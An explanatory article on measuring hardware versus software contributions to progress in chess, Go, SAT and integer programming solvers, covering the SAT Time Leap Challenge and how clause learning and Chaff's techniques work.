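# Hardware and software contributions to progress in chess, Go, SAT and integer programming solvers

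## The four kinds of program and how their progress is measured

Chess engines, Go programs, SAT solvers and integer programming solvers all search for a good answer among a very large number of candidates. Chess engines and Go programs choose moves. SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true, and engineers use them to look for faults in chips and software. Integer programming solvers look for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of crews, trucks or factory shifts, have to be whole numbers. All four have improved enormously over decades of work, partly because computers got faster and partly because the programs got better. A separate question is how much computing the programmers needed to find the better methods and confirm that they worked.

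### Four small examples

In chess, suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has 17 legal moves. A program that tries each one and then looks for Black's replies will find that moving the rook to a8 puts Black in check with no legal reply, which is checkmate.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A stone is captured and removed when there is no empty point next to it or to any stone connected to it. If Black holds three of the four points around a lone white stone, Black can capture it by playing on the fourth, or White can play there first and try to escape. A Go program has to judge whether playing there is worth more than playing on any of several hundred other points, usually long before anyone can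 count the territory.

A SAT solver might receive the formula (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z). Each bracket is a clause, and all three clauses must be true. The first two together require y to be true, and the third then requires z to be true, so the formula has a solution whatever the value of x. If a fourth clause, (not y or not z), were added, the formula would have no solution, and the solver would have to prove that all eight possible assignments of true and false to the three variables fail.

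A small example of an integer program is to make 3x + 2y as large as possible, where 2x + y is at most 7, x + 3y is at most 9, and x and y are whole numbers of zero or more. Twelve pairs meet these limits. Without the whole-number rule, this would be a linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve, and the best answer would be x = 2.4 and y = 2.2, with a value of 11.6. Rounding that answer to (2, 2) gives only 10, while the best whole-number answer, (3, 1), gives 11. In larger problems, often only some of the variables must be whole numbers, so the field is usually called mixed-integer programming (MIP).

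### Searching faster and searching less

The number of candidates grows exponentially in all four tasks. Each variable added to a SAT formula doubles the number of possible assignments, so 100 variables allow about 10^30. The same is true of an integer program made up of yes-or-no decisions. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so there are about 1.8 billion possible sequences of six half-moves (three by each player). A Go position has about 250 legal moves, which gives more than 200 trillion sequences of the same length.

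A program can therefore improve by getting through candidates faster or by examining fewer of them. If a program tries everything, a computer 1,000 times faster adds only about ten variables to the largest formula it can manage, or about two half-moves in chess. A chess program that can justifiably consider only six moves per position instead of 35 can look twelve half-moves ahead with roughly the work it previously needed to look six ahead. The small examples already contain such shortcuts. Once a SAT solver has worked out that y must be true, it can ignore the four assignments in which y is false. In the integer programming example, the linear program shows that no pair can be worth more than 11.6. Since 3x + 2y is a whole number whenever x and y are, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a pair worth 11.

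Most integer programming solvers use branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and discards those that provably cannot beat the best solution found. Measurements on real problems show gains both from examining fewer cases and from processing each case faster. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers of about 2001, running on an 870 MHz Pentium III, with the best of 2020, running on a modern desktop processor. On a problem named mas76, the number of cases fell from 467,454 to 192,719 and the running time from 198 seconds to 3.5, a factor of 57. On another, bell5, the cases fell from 687,056 to 915 and the time from 411 seconds to 0.03, a factor of 13,700. Speed per case, found by dividing the time factor by the reduction in cases, rose roughly 20-fold on both problems, so nearly all of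 the difference between 57 and 13,700 comes from searching less. In an exception to this pattern, the new solver examined slightly more cases than the old one on a problem named air05 but still finished 209 times sooner.

### Hardware speedup, software gain and two uses of computing

Those factors combine the effects of a new program and a new machine. The hardware speedup is how much faster the same program runs on a newer machine. Koch and colleagues estimated it by running one old LP solver on both of their computers, and found an average factor of 21, with a range from 16 to nearly 47 across 33 problems. The software gain, which many authors call algorithmic progress, is the improvement from running a newer program on the same machine.

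Hardware and software contributions can never be separated perfectly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) acknowledge in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that programmers write code to exploit new hardware features, and chip designers respond to the demands of modern programs. Part of a software gain may therefore appear only on newer or larger machines, and that part is adaptation to hardware.

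A second distinction is between run-time compute, which a finished program uses to play a move or solve a problem, and development compute, which its developers use to test, tune or train it before release. Software gains are measured on the same machine, usually with the same running time, so they largely account for run-time compute but not for development compute. Two chess engines can play equally well on the same laptop even if developers improved one with an afternoon's thought and the other with millions of test games.

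Development compute can be large even for a program that runs on one processor core. A developer who changes a SAT solver usually has to run it on a collection of problems to learn whether the change helps, because there is little theory to predict the answer. The main track of the SAT Competition uses 300 to 600 problems and allows 5,000 seconds for each, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Testing one version of a solver this way would take at most 17 to 35 days of processor time. A good solver takes less because it finishes many problems early, but a developer may try dozens of changes before one succeeds.

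### Ratings, solved instances and time ratios

Games need a yardstick other than running time, because a program uses whatever time the clock allows. Chess and Go programmers use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only differences matter. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For D = 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A program rated 200 points above its opponent should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. The international chess federation, FIDE, rates human players from printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to them. The current table, from FIDE (2023), has the same 0.76 for any difference from 198 to 206 points.

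Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so an engine's rating on one list cannot be compared directly with a grandmaster's on another. Rating points also do not translate directly into speed. For the chess engine Stockfish, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil et al., 2024) approximates the conversion with a constant rate, treating a gain of D points as a speedup by a factor of exp(D/143). At that rate, about 99 points equal a doubling of speed.

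Progress in SAT solvers is usually measured by the number of instances, or individual problems, they solve within a time limit. The winner of the SAT Competition's main track in 2026 solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The competition's ranking also accounts for speed by adding up each solver's running times, with every unsolved instance counted as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit.

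The number of instances a solver solves depends heavily on which instances are in the set. When Fichte and colleagues ran the solver Glucose on a collection from the early 1990s, it solved 225 of 241 instances within 900 seconds, most of them in less than one second. Such a collection can hardly distinguish modern solvers. They chose a later set of 200 instances, of which Glucose solved 189 in an average of 86 seconds.

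Researchers who study LP and MIP solvers more often report time ratios, which are the old running time divided by the new one. These ratios vary so much that the choice of average matters. For nine problems that Koch and colleagues list, the ratios range from 33 to 43,725. Their ordinary mean is about 6,800, almost entirely because of two extreme problems. Their geometric mean, the ninth root of the product of the nine ratios, is about 565. The geometric mean also treats gains and losses evenly. If a program becomes 100 times faster on one problem and 100 times slower on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, while the ordinary mean is about 50. Many benchmarks use a shifted geometric mean of the running times, which adds a constant such as one second to each time so that differences between very short times do not dominate the average.

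Timeouts also distort the measured speedup. If the old solver is still running at a limit of 10,000 seconds and the new one needs 10 seconds, the recorded ratio is 1,000, even if the true ratio is much higher. Hernandez and Brown note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that a maximum search time in MIP benchmarks makes the earlier, weaker solvers look better than they were. Researchers can also overstate the speedup by choosing the test after seeing what the old solvers cannot do. Koch and colleagues warn that one can reach any speedup factor by adding instances that defeat the old solver and then allowing it more time, so a speedup figure means little without its test set and time limit.

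### Why forecasters study these programs

People who forecast AI progress are interested in these fields partly because few other kinds of software have such clear scores over so many years. There have been regular competitions for SAT solvers since 2002, and researchers can compare different commercial releases of LP and MIP solvers on the same machine.

Forecasters also want to know whether software can improve mainly through ideas that take little computing to find and test. If it can, many researchers, human or automated, could improve it quickly on the computers they already have. But if each improvement takes a lot of computing to find or confirm, the supply of computers limits the pace no matter how many researchers there are.

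Economists study part of this progress by estimating the returns to research. A return above 1 means, roughly, that doubling research effort eventually more than doubles the software's efficiency. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of advanced AI, describes returns in ordinary software as perhaps the most relevant available proxy for returns in AI research. It reports median estimates above 1 for several fields, including SAT solvers and linear programming, though without statistical significance. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its default return of 1.25 from estimates in fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

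These figures are only indirect evidence of how much progress can come from ideas that take little compute to develop. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the engine's distributed testing platform. Those tests use compute, so a return on research effort estimated from them cannot show how far the same programmers would have got by thought alone.

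### Grace's survey of 2013

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first broad attempt to compare the contributions of hardware and software to progress. Grace wanted evidence about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Past progress in algorithms might show how quickly software improves, whether it improves smoothly or in jumps, and how much of the improvement comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. The report covered SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes integer programming) and machine learning.

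Overall, Grace found that gains from software had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. For speedups, this comparison is most naturally made on a logarithmic scale. If hardware became 1,000 times faster over some period, software would have contributed a further factor of between about 32 and 1,000, which is between a third and a half of total progress on that scale.

The evidence for this estimate was uneven. Grace mostly estimated software's contribution by subtracting an approximate hardware contribution from overall progress, and described the resulting estimates for chess as very noisy. Hardware's share of the progress in factoring remained unclear. The physics examples came from a publication that argued for more support for large simulations, which gave its writers a reason to pick impressive cases. Grace also collected much less evidence on the effort behind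 software gains than on their size, because hours of work and borrowed ideas are harder to measure than results.

Grace warned more generally that the algorithms people write about may be the ones that improved unusually fast, and that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those that are not. Many of the estimates are therefore better read as "optimistic rather than representative". Competitions planned in advance are better evidence than retrospective accounts. The SAT data support this, since progress was much slower in competitions than on problems chosen afterwards. Integer programming, too, had attracted attention partly because it had done so well.

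Later work gives reason to take the warning seriously. The forecasting group AI Impacts repeated the 50 to 100 percent estimate in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), but "with low confidence" and without re-examining it. Sherry and Thompson surveyed a broader range of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) because earlier claims about the pace of progress rested on limited data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews this literature and also finds software gains comparable to hardware gains in the fields studied, though some fields stagnated. The evidence for rough parity thus comes from well-studied and mostly successful fields. Grace suggested that obtaining the historical programs and running them on modern machines would be a more reliable way to establish parity, even in those fields.

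## Swapping old and new solvers between old and new machines

Grace suggested running historical programs on modern machines. A fuller experiment also runs modern programs on old machines. One old and one new program, each run on one old and one new machine, make four combinations. These give two estimates of the software gain, one on each machine, and two estimates of the hardware gain, one with each program. The two estimates in each pair usually differ, and the main problem in interpreting such experiments is how to account for the difference.

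In 2020, Fichte and colleagues ran all four combinations of old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines, and called the experiment the Time Leap Challenge. They took the idea from a thought experiment about integer programming in Sebastian Stiller's popular book on algorithms. Their version compared new solvers on a computer from 1999 with old solvers on a computer from 2019.

### The SAT Time Leap Challenge

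The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one had Intel Xeon Silver 4112 processors, with a base speed of 2.6 GHz, and 128 GB of memory. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003). The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), which won that year's competition. All six use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a search method that adds a new clause to the formula after each dead end to avoid repeating it.

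Every solver ran on the same 200 instances on both machines, with a timeout of 900 seconds per instance. Fichte and colleagues also capped memory at 512 MB, because Intel machines of about 2002 rarely had more. The table shows how many instances each solver solved. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical solver that matches the fastest of a group's three solvers on each instance, so it solves every instance that at least one of them can solve.

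| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| *Virtual best of the old solvers* | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | 94 | 191 |
| *Virtual best of the new solvers* | 124 | 198 |

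The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 instances on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. The virtual best solvers tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

### Dividing the gain

Between the old virtual best solver on the old machine and the new one on the new machine, the count rises from 87 to 198, a gain of 111. Changing only the machine adds 37 instances, and changing only the solvers also adds 37. That accounts for 74 of the 111. The remaining 37 are the interaction:

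198 − 124 − 124 + 87 = 37

This part of the gain appears only when both changes happen together, so it can't be attributed to hardware or software alone. Counting the new machine first credits hardware with 37 instances and software with 74, while counting the new solvers first reverses the figures. A common compromise is to average over both orders, which gives each side 55.5 instances, or half the total gain.

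The interaction between hardware and software is even larger in the solver averages. The new machine alone adds about 27 instances and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138, so the interaction accounts for 70, or half of the total gain. Software contributes 41 instances (30 percent of the gain) if it is counted first and 111 (80 percent) if it is counted second. The average over both orders is 76 instances, or 55 percent, but averaging is a convention for splitting the interaction. The experiment itself shows only that software's share is between 30 and 80 percent.

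### Wrong answers and a corrected version

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the first version of the experiment "bogus" because it did not check whether the solvers' answers were right. On one instance from the 2012 competition, zChaff reports within a tenth of a second that the formula has a solution, without trying a value for any variable. Grasp gives the same wrong answer, while other solvers find that there is no solution. Biere and colleagues counted nine such discrepancies for the old solvers on the new machine, and argued that removing them would make the new solvers look much better.

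Fichte and colleagues published a corrected version in 2021. They dropped zChaff because of its nine wrong answers, and Grasp because a bug in its formula-reading code made it behave unpredictably. (Grasp's original scores look odd in hindsight, since it solved only three more instances on a machine with about six times the clock speed.) They replaced the two solvers with Forklift and Jerusat, both from 2003. They also ran the new machine at its base speed of 2.6 GHz instead of 3.0 GHz to make the results easier to reproduce.

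| | Old solvers, old machine | Old solvers, new machine | New solvers, old machine | New solvers, new machine | Interaction | Software share, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual best, first version | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | +37 | 50% |
| Virtual best, corrected | 53 | 134 | 124 | 198 | −7 | 47% |
| Solver average, first version | 53 | 80 | 94 | 191 | +70 | 55% |
| Solver average, corrected | 41 | 91 | 92 | 186 | +45 | 51% |

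The correction narrowed the new solvers' average lead over the old solvers on the new machine from about 14 instances to fewer than 2, although Biere and colleagues had expected it to help the new solvers. The new solvers' virtual best solver also fell behind that of the old solvers, with 124 instances solved against 134. The old solvers gained because Fichte and colleagues replaced the faulty programs with better ones instead of just subtracting the wrong answers. On the new machine, zChaff drops from 71 instances to 62 in the corrected figures, but Forklift, one of the replacements, solves 105.

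The share for software stays close to half in all four rows, but the interaction changes sign between rows. For these solvers and instances, the experiment therefore supports at most rough parity between hardware and software. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte et al., 2023), a later article by the same three researchers and Daniel Le Berre, cites the challenge as confirmation that algorithmic progress "dominates", but the corrected figures do not show that.

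### Why counts leave a remainder

The interaction in these tables arises partly from counting solved instances. Suppose a new machine and a new solver each make solving 10 times faster, independently of each other, and the timeout is 900 seconds. An instance that originally took 50,000 seconds takes 5,000 with either improvement and 500 with both. Only the combination solves it in time, so it adds 1 to the interaction. An instance that originally took 5,000 seconds takes 500 with either improvement. It is counted once in each improvement's separate gain but only once in their combined gain, so it subtracts 1.

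The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how many instances lie far beyond the timeout and how many lie just beyond it. It also depends on the size of the collection. In the corrected virtual best figures, the new machine alone adds 81 instances and the new solvers alone add 71. Added to the original 53, these gains would make 205, but there were only 200 instances to solve, so the interaction had to be negative.

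Speed ratios avoid this problem because they multiply. In the example, the combined speedup is 10 × 10 = 100 for every instance, and each improvement contributes exactly half on a logarithmic scale. Researchers who compare integer programming solvers can therefore divide an overall speedup by a hardware factor and attribute the rest to software. This leaves a remainder only if the new machine speeds up the two solvers by different factors. If the old solver runs 10 times faster on it and the new solver runs 15 times faster, the extra factor of 1.5 comes from combining the new solver with the new machine, and it may indicate that the solver's methods suit that machine.

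However, time ratios can be calculated only when every combination of solver and machine finishes. In the corrected experiment, the three old solvers on the old machine finished only 53 of the 200 instances between them. The other 147 have no baseline time, and these are mostly the instances where progress occurred.

### Better software and better-adapted software

The two software gains can also differ because new software may be better adapted to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attributed progress to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Published figures make it fairly easy to separate the first two, but not to measure the third.

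Christiano proposed measuring it with two matches. In one, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old engine would need to catch up. More formally, let C_old(L) and C_new(L) be the amounts of computing that the old and new programs need to reach performance level L. The software gain at that level is

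G(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

and the part that comes from adaptation is G at the modern level divided by G at the old level. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine beats the old one with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. The software gain is 100 at the old level and 10,000 at the modern level, so adaptation accounts for a factor of 100.

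The software gain measured between the same two solvers can depend heavily on the machine's speed. Suppose an old SAT solver needs 2^n steps for a formula with n variables. A new solver searches more cleverly but does more bookkeeping, and needs 1,024 × 2^(n/2) steps. On an old machine that can take 2^20 steps (about a million) before the timeout, both can solve formulas with up to 20 variables, so there is no software gain. On a machine 1,024 times faster, which can take 2^30 steps, the old solver can handle 30 variables and the new one 40. The old solver would need another 1,024-fold increase in speed to reach 40, so the software gain at the modern level of performance is 1,024.

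Both answers are valid. The modern level is the right one for someone who wants to know how much computing power it would have taken to get today's results with old software. Christiano was more interested in what would happen if research effort grew enormously, so he considered the gain without adaptation the important figure. Progress measured at the modern level over a long period includes the benefit of software catching up with faster machines, which might not continue if the machines stopped improving. The gain at the old level may understate what programmers could have achieved, because few people still try to write better programs for weak computers.

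*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing to match a 2021 version, and that the 2021 version could match the 2013 one with about a thirtieth of the computing. These ratios are nearly the same, so there was little sign of adaptation over those eight years, although the second is based on only ten games.

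Several SAT results look more like adaptation. In the first version of the experiment, MapleSat19 solved more instances than any other solver on the 2019 machine, but on the 1999 machine it solved only 77, while Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues were surprised and had no good explanation. They suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. The corrected version produced the same pattern, with 72 instances against 105. Fichte and colleagues considered whether MapleSat19 had run out of memory, since it keeps a record of learned clauses even after deleting them, but they did not see this happen. It solved 187 instances on the new machine under the same 512 MB memory cap.

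MapleSat19 might also need more steps before its methods help, on any kind of processor. Biere and colleagues describe a 2016 solver from the same series that changes its rule for choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, then solves many of the 2002 competition's instances very quickly. This schedule suits the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, but a run that ends at 900 seconds never reaches the change. Later solvers in the series switch more regularly, so this schedule cannot explain MapleSat19's result. Running MapleSat19 on the new machine with a much shorter timeout would help show whether it needs more steps or a different processor. Either need would count as adaptation to bigger computers in Christiano's sense.

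Lingeling, another solver that Fichte and colleagues tested, behaved similarly. In the corrected figures, its 2019 version solved one more instance than its 2011 version on the new machine (178 against 177) but 13 fewer on the old machine (67 against 80). However, the 2013 version solved more instances than either on both machines, so adaptation to hardware is not the whole explanation.

The largest effect of this kind appears in two solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the same plain style and that nobody had tuned for particular hardware. One uses CDCL, and the other uses DPLL, the older method of backtracking without learning clauses. The CDCL solver solved 30 instances on the old machine and 98 on the new one, which had the benefit of 20 years of hardware progress, while the DPLL solver solved 6 on both. This resembles the two imaginary solvers, because a method whose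 work grows more slowly with the size of the problem gains more from each increase in speed.

These smaller comparisons are also sensitive to errors. In the first version of the paper, Knuth's DPLL solver with a preprocessor (a program that simplifies the formula before the search) solved 4 instances on the old machine and 45 on the new one, which Fichte and colleagues singled out as remarkable. In the corrected version, it solved 12 on both.

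### Missing code and modern tools

Fichte and colleagues compare looking for 20-year-old solvers to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege seems to be lost, so they had to use the surviving executable. They also found an executable of BerkMin, a strong solver of the early 2000s, but could not get it to run on a modern operating system. When the preservation project SAT Heritage later supplied a working copy of BerkMin and its successor Forklift, the best individual score for an old solver on the new machine rose from 93 to 105. This increase of 12 was almost as large as the original difference between the two teams' averages.

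Both computers ran recent operating systems, because old versions of Linux have no drivers for a 2019 machine. Fichte and colleagues also used recent compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, so any old solver that they compiled from source benefited from two decades of progress in compilers. Although this is progress in software, the experiment does not measure it as a software gain, because it is present in all four combinations. Some old solvers, however, crashed or solved fewer instances as 64-bit programs, so Fichte and colleagues compiled them for 32 bits.

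Two other choices limited how much hardware could contribute. The 512 MB memory cap left almost all of the new machine's memory unused, although raising it to 1 GB made minimal difference for the solvers that Fichte and colleagues ran with both limits. They also tested only solvers that run on a single processor core, so the new machine's additional cores did not help.

The time spans were also unequal. In the corrected version, all the old solvers date from 2003 and the new ones from 2016 and 2019, an average gap of about 15 years, while the two machines are 20 years apart. Equal contributions over those periods would mean that software improved somewhat faster per year.

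The choice of instances matters most. Fichte and colleagues rejected the early collections because they are too easy for modern solvers, and the full sets from later competitions because many of the instances were too large to run on the old machine. Any experiment that includes a 1999 computer has to leave out such large instances, but solving them is most likely to require both a new solver and a new machine. The collection they chose may also favour the new solvers, because developers had widely used it for tuning. Biere and colleagues raise the same concern about their own work, since developers test new techniques on instances from past competitions.

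Experiments that use only modern machines can include larger instances. Biere and colleagues repaired old solvers to compile with modern tools, then ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 on one type of machine from 2016, using six competition sets and the full 5,000-second time limit. Newer solvers generally solved more instances on every set. In *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues did the same for 29 automated planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They enlarged the old competition problems to challenge modern planners. The best planner from 2000 solved 537 problems, and the best from 2023 solved 953. However, a planner from 2000 solved all 30 problems of one type, while almost no other planner solved more than 20 of them. These comparisons measure the software gain only on modern hardware, so they cannot separate better software from software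 that has adapted to bigger computers.

Researchers disagree about which modern program should run on an old machine. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call for entries, because developers would then optimise modern solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison. Christiano wanted the modern program that works best on very small computers, ideally from a team still working on that problem. By that standard, the 72 instances MapleSat19 solved on the old machine are irrelevant, and the 105 Glucose solved are a minimum for what modern ideas could achieve there. Christiano also asked experimenters to exclude knowledge that large computers had produced during development, such as tables of solved chess endgames, or at least to measure its effect. A new program that uses such knowledge on an old machine benefits from computation done on newer hardware, and the experiment would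 count that benefit as software progress.

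## Conflict-driven clause learning and the speedup of SAT solvers

Knuth's CDCL solver gained far more from a faster machine than his DPLL solver did. Both methods make guesses and draw conclusions in the same way, but they differ in what they do after reaching a dead end.

### Backtracking and unit propagation

DPLL is named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. Davis and Putnam's 1960 method removed variables from a formula one at a time, which created so many new clauses that it could run out of memory. In 1962 Davis, Logemann and Loveland replaced it with a backtracking search.

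The solver starts with a decision, picking a variable that has no value yet and guessing true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. The solver then applies this rule, called unit propagation, until nothing more follows or until all the literals in some clause are false, which is a conflict. After a conflict, DPLL goes back to the latest decision for which it has tried only one value and tries the other. If no such decision remains, the formula has no solution.

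Backtracking one decision at a time wastes work when the latest decisions did not contribute to the conflict. Lintao Zhang, who helped write the solver Chaff, considers this method acceptable for randomly generated formulas but bad for formulas from practical applications (Zhang, in *SAT-Solving*).

### One formula, step by step

CDCL finds out which assignments caused the conflict, and adds a clause that rules them out. The example below simplifies one from a lecture by another of Chaff's creators, Malik, in *Boolean Satisfiability*. It has nine variables and seven clauses:

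1. (a or not b or not e)
2. (a or e or f)
3. (c or g)
4. (not b or not d or h)
5. (not d or e or not h)
6. (d or e or not k)
7. (d or k or not f)

Suppose the solver makes these four decisions:

| Level | Decision | What follows by unit propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = false | nothing |
| 2 | b = true | e = false (clause 1), then f = true (clause 2) |
| 3 | c = false | g = true (clause 3) |
| 4 | d = true | h = true (clause 4), but also h = false (clause 5) |

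While it propagates, the solver records which earlier assignments forced each new one in an implication graph, whose arrows lead from causes to consequences. Here, arrows lead from b = true and d = true to h = true, and from d = true and e = false to h = false. So b and d can't both be true while e is false, and the solver learns clause 8, (not b or not d or e). Clause 8 follows logically from clauses 4 and 5, so adding it removes no solutions.

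The learned clause also determines how far the solver goes back. Its variables got their values at levels 2 and 4, none at level 3, so the solver jumps straight back to level 2 (a backjump) and drops the decision about c. Clause 8 then immediately makes d false.

With d false, clause 6 makes k false and clause 7 makes k true, which is a second conflict. The solver again traces the causes back: d was set because of b and e, f because of a and e, and e because of a and b. The conflict therefore follows from a = false and b = true, so the solver learns clause 9, (a or not b), and jumps to level 1, where clause 9 makes b false. Setting c, d and e to true then satisfies every clause.

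CDCL encountered two conflicts before finding this solution. With the same order of decisions, DPLL would encounter four, because after failing with both values of d it would change c and fail with both values of d again. If there were ten irrelevant decisions like c between b and d, DPLL would go through the same pair of failures 1,024 times, while CDCL would still encounter only two conflicts.

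### Where clause learning came from

Marques-Silva and Sakallah brought this kind of conflict analysis to SAT with their solver Grasp, described in *GRASP* (1996). The term CDCL came later, and Biere and colleagues trace it to Ryan's master's thesis, *Efficient Algorithms for Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2004).

Much of the idea already existed elsewhere. Artificial intelligence researchers had studied jumping back over irrelevant decisions in constraint satisfaction and in truth maintenance systems, which track the assumptions behind each conclusion. Their programs also recorded "nogoods", combinations of assignments that cannot all hold. Some programs that generate tests for faulty chips used related techniques. Marques-Silva and Sakallah tied the analysis closely to unit propagation, so a learned clause can include values the solver derived, such as e in clause 8, as well as its decisions.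 They also let users limit the number and length of the clauses the solver added. At about the same time, Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag combined similar techniques from constraint satisfaction in their solver relsat.

Clause learning is thus the clearest case in SAT of a large improvement that began as an idea. Its creators adapted a known principle to a new setting, and a formula of seven clauses is enough to show why it should help. Its practical benefits were less clear at first. In the 1996 paper, Grasp beat two recent solvers on most of the test problems, but not all.

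### What made Chaff fast

Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues' (2001) solver, Chaff, kept Grasp's approach to conflict analysis almost unchanged but was 10 to 100 times faster on difficult problems. They attributed the speedup to efficient engineering of the basic search steps, not to better learning.

Most solvers of the time spent over 90 percent of their running time on unit propagation. The obvious method is to count the false literals in each clause and update the count whenever another becomes false. But a clause of N literals forces nothing until N − 1 of them are false, so most of these updates are useless. Chaff instead watches two non-false literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another non-false literal to watch. If all the others are false, the second watched literal has to be true.

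If a solver watches the literals p and q in the clause (p or q or r or s or t), it can make r, s and t false without looking at the clause. If p then becomes false, the solver visits the clause, finds no other literal to watch, and makes q true. The watches can stay where they are after backtracking, whereas a solver that keeps counts has to restore them. An earlier solver, SATO, also watched two literals, but it moved the watches only inwards from the two ends of the clause, so backtracking took as much work as assigning values.

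Watching literals saves the most work on long clauses, and learned clauses can be very long. Malik gives figures for a formula from the verification of an industrial processor, with one million variables and four million clauses. Chaff solved it in three hours after 1.5 million decisions, adding about 200,000 clauses with some 190 million literals, or 950 per clause on average. A solver that kept counts would visit a clause of that length whenever any of its 950 literals became false.

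These visits are slow because a clause from a database of millions is often missing from the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. The processor then has to wait for the much slower main memory. Moskewicz and colleagues considered memory access the main bottleneck in most SAT solvers. *Cache performance of SAT solvers*, an experimental comparison of several methods of unit propagation, concluded that a data structure suited to the cache is a key element of an efficient solver. Watched literals are engineering, because they reduce memory traffic without changing the logic of the search. Part of their benefit is probably adaptation to hardware, since it depends on memory being slow compared with the processor.

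### Choosing the next variable

Chaff's other main contribution was a rule for choosing decisions, the Variable State Independent Decaying Sum (VSIDS). Each literal has a counter that goes up by one whenever the solver adds a clause containing that literal. The solver picks the unassigned literal with the highest counter, and periodically divides all the counters by a constant. If the constant is 2, a literal that appeared in eight old clauses has a counter of 1 after three divisions, and a literal that appeared in two new clauses overtakes it.

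VSIDS directs the search toward variables involved in recent conflicts. It also takes little computation, because its counters change only when the solver learns a clause. A popular earlier rule chose the literal that appeared in the most unsatisfied clauses, which required the solver to track the state of every clause. Watched literals are fast because they avoid this tracking, and VSIDS does not need it. The two techniques therefore work well together, and it is difficult to say how much of the speedup comes from each.

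Moskewicz and colleagues credited VSIDS alone with roughly a tenfold improvement on their hardest problems. Better engineering of propagation also seems unlikely to explain the whole speedup. If a solver spends 90 percent of its time on propagation, making propagation instantaneous speeds it up only 10 times. A 100-fold speedup requires a better search, or a solver that spends a much larger share of its running time on propagation.

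Chaff's developers arrived at the rule by implementing and testing the existing decision rules. They found that the usual way of judging rules, by the number of decisions needed, was misleading. A rule that needs fewer decisions can still be slower, because each decision can lead to more propagation and the rule itself can take a long time to compute. Even random choice did well on the problems in an earlier study by Marques-Silva. They therefore judged rules by running time alone.

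The largest speedups came on formulas from microprocessor verification. The time limit was usually 1,000 seconds per formula, but 100 seconds in a few cases.

| Test set | Formulas | Grasp | SATO | Chaff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS 1.0 | 48 | 5 unsolved | 5 unsolved | all solved in 48 seconds |
| SSS 1.0a | 8 | 6 unsolved | 6 unsolved | all solved in 20 seconds |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 | 100 | not competitive | 32 of 41 attempts failed | all solved in 457 seconds |
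| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 | 4 | 2 of 3 attempts failed | 2 of 3 attempts failed | all solved in 735 seconds |
| VLIW-SAT 1.0 | 100 | 19 of 20 attempts failed | 19 of 20 attempts failed | all solved in 3,143 seconds |

On an older and mostly easier collection, Chaff was only comparable to SATO. The two solvers took 98 and 100 seconds on a set of pigeonhole problems, in which each pigeon must have its own hole but there is one hole too few.

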